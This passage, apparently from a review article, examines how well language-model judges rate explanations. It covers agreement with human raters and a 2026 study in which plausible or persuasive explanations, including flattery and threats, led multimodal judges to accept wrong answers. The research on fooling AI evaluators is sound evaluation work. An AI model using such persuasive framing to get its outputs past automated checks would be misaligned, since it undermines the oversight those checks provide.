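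The correlation of 0.693 also mixes agreement about which qualities score higher with agreement about which explanations are better. GPT-5.4 gave explanations an average of 5.70 out of 7 for clarity but only 2.89 for usefulness in taking action. If people also find the explanations clearer than they are useful, the combined correlation will be high even if people and the judge disagree about which explanation is best. Someone choosing between explanations needs agreement within each quality, but there the correlation was 1.0 for simplicity, 0.389 for clarity and −0.894 for usefulness in taking action. Each of these correlations is based on only four explanations, all about the same telephone customer, so they are too uncertain to support a conclusion either way. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these patterns exploratory.

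Wang and colleagues gave their judges a harder task, because compressing a model changed its explanations only slightly. For one type, the difference in human ratings was just 1.3%. People could still detect some difference, since their ratings agreed fairly well with one another. The judges also agreed with one another (kappa was generally above 0.69 for coherence), but not with the people. Wang and colleagues suggest that when differences are this small, judges rely on surface features such as fluency and length. Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right, because they may all be relying on the same features.

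Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues used a more favourable design. Their explanations came from four models and ranged from ordinary sentences to logical formulas, so the differences between them were probably large. The judge could also see the image and check claims against it.

Language model judges also seem to agree with people more when the question is specific. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) used judges to assess 24 explanations of software failures. The judges agreed closely with people about causes and suggested actions, but less about whether an explanation was brief enough. People also disagreed with each other about brevity, so there may have been no clear standard for a judge to match. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found a kappa of only 0.48 between judges and people on whether a plan for testing an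 explanation was sound. Human raters also agreed less about this than about other criteria, and the researchers decided not to use it as an official score.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language model judges with an expert on whether selected passages from 30 European Court of Human Rights documents gave enough support for a predicted outcome. Most judges reached only fair agreement with the expert, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, and even that estimate was unreliable with so few documents. The judges also often disagreed with one another.

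High agreement with people doesn't show that a judge can recognise a faithful explanation. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely each explanation reflected the real reasoning of the model being explained. They also tested each explanation by removing the inputs it listed as most important and measuring how much the model's output changed. The correlation between the ratings and the test results was −0.127. The ratings did correlate strongly with how stable an explanation was under small changes to the input, but this may be because explanations from one tool, SHAP, scored higher on both than those from another, LIME. The prompt named the tool, so GPT-5.4 could also have relied on SHAP's reputation in its training data.

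### Plausible explanations that mislead judges

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges against known facts instead of human opinion. They gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The images included medical scans and charts. Of the 180 proposed answers, 96 were wrong. For each proposed answer, the researchers varied only the explanation that came with it.

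Some explanations simply justified the answer, some gave the step-by-step reasoning that had produced it, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or threats. Cai and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate the probability that each explanation entailed "The answer is …".

| Explanation | Entailment score | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
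| None | – | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 0.695 | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.489 | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | About 0.60 | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary justifications misled the judges about as much as deliberate persuasion did. The judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had rated "definitely incorrect" once those answers came with a plausible explanation.

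The entailment scores are high even though more than half of the answers were wrong. We should expect this, because the explanations were written to support whatever answer they came with, and some end by stating it. In one example, about a chart of national incomes, the justification includes "Ethiopia is the correct choice", which makes the entailment trivial. The scores also don't show which explanations are most misleading. Judges rejected the fewest wrong answers when they saw step-by-step reasoning, even though it had the lowest entailment score of the three types.

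Two controls suggest that the content of the explanations mattered. One was a vague paragraph about "key visual elements" that would fit any image, and the other was reasoning borrowed from a different question. Their entailment scores were 0.002 and 0.032, and both made judges slightly or much more likely to reject answers. A judge can therefore use an entailment check to see whether an explanation supports its answer, but here that support misled the judges.

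Because judges also rejected fewer right answers, their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. To separate the ability to tell right from wrong from a general willingness to accept answers, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R the share of right answers rejected, then

discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

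criterion = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. With the average rates in the table, a plain justification changes discrimination from about 0.54 to 0.61 and the criterion from −0.46 to −0.84. In other words, judges were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but needed less convincing to accept either. Averaging over the individual judges, Cai and colleagues found a similar shift in the criterion (−0.39) and no clear change in discrimination.

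The effect was largest in open models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected *more* wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The researchers set the judges' reasoning to the lowest level available, which may have made them easier to mislead, but the effect persisted in a separate test in which judges had to reason before giving a verdict. It also appeared on easy questions, which the judges could answer correctly 93% of the time by themselves. On these questions, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

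Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges also favoured answers because of their position in a list, their length, or their having been written by the judge's own model. An evaluator can correct for position by asking again with the order swapped. Plausibility is harder to correct for because it is part of what people want in an explanation. Telling judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with persuasive explanations alone, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. But one instruction that helped one model greatly made another slightly worse.

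The effect on judges' ratings of wrong answers was even larger when the answer and explanation came as a single piece of text, as they usually do in practice. An evaluator could adapt Cai and colleagues' design to test whether judges recognise explanations. The evaluator would show a judge two valid arguments containing only true statements, such as one that infers the length of a shadow from the height of a pole and one that infers the height from the shadow, and ask which explains its conclusion. The flagpole example will have appeared many times in a model's training data, so the evaluator would need pairs from new cases in which experiments have established the direction of cause.
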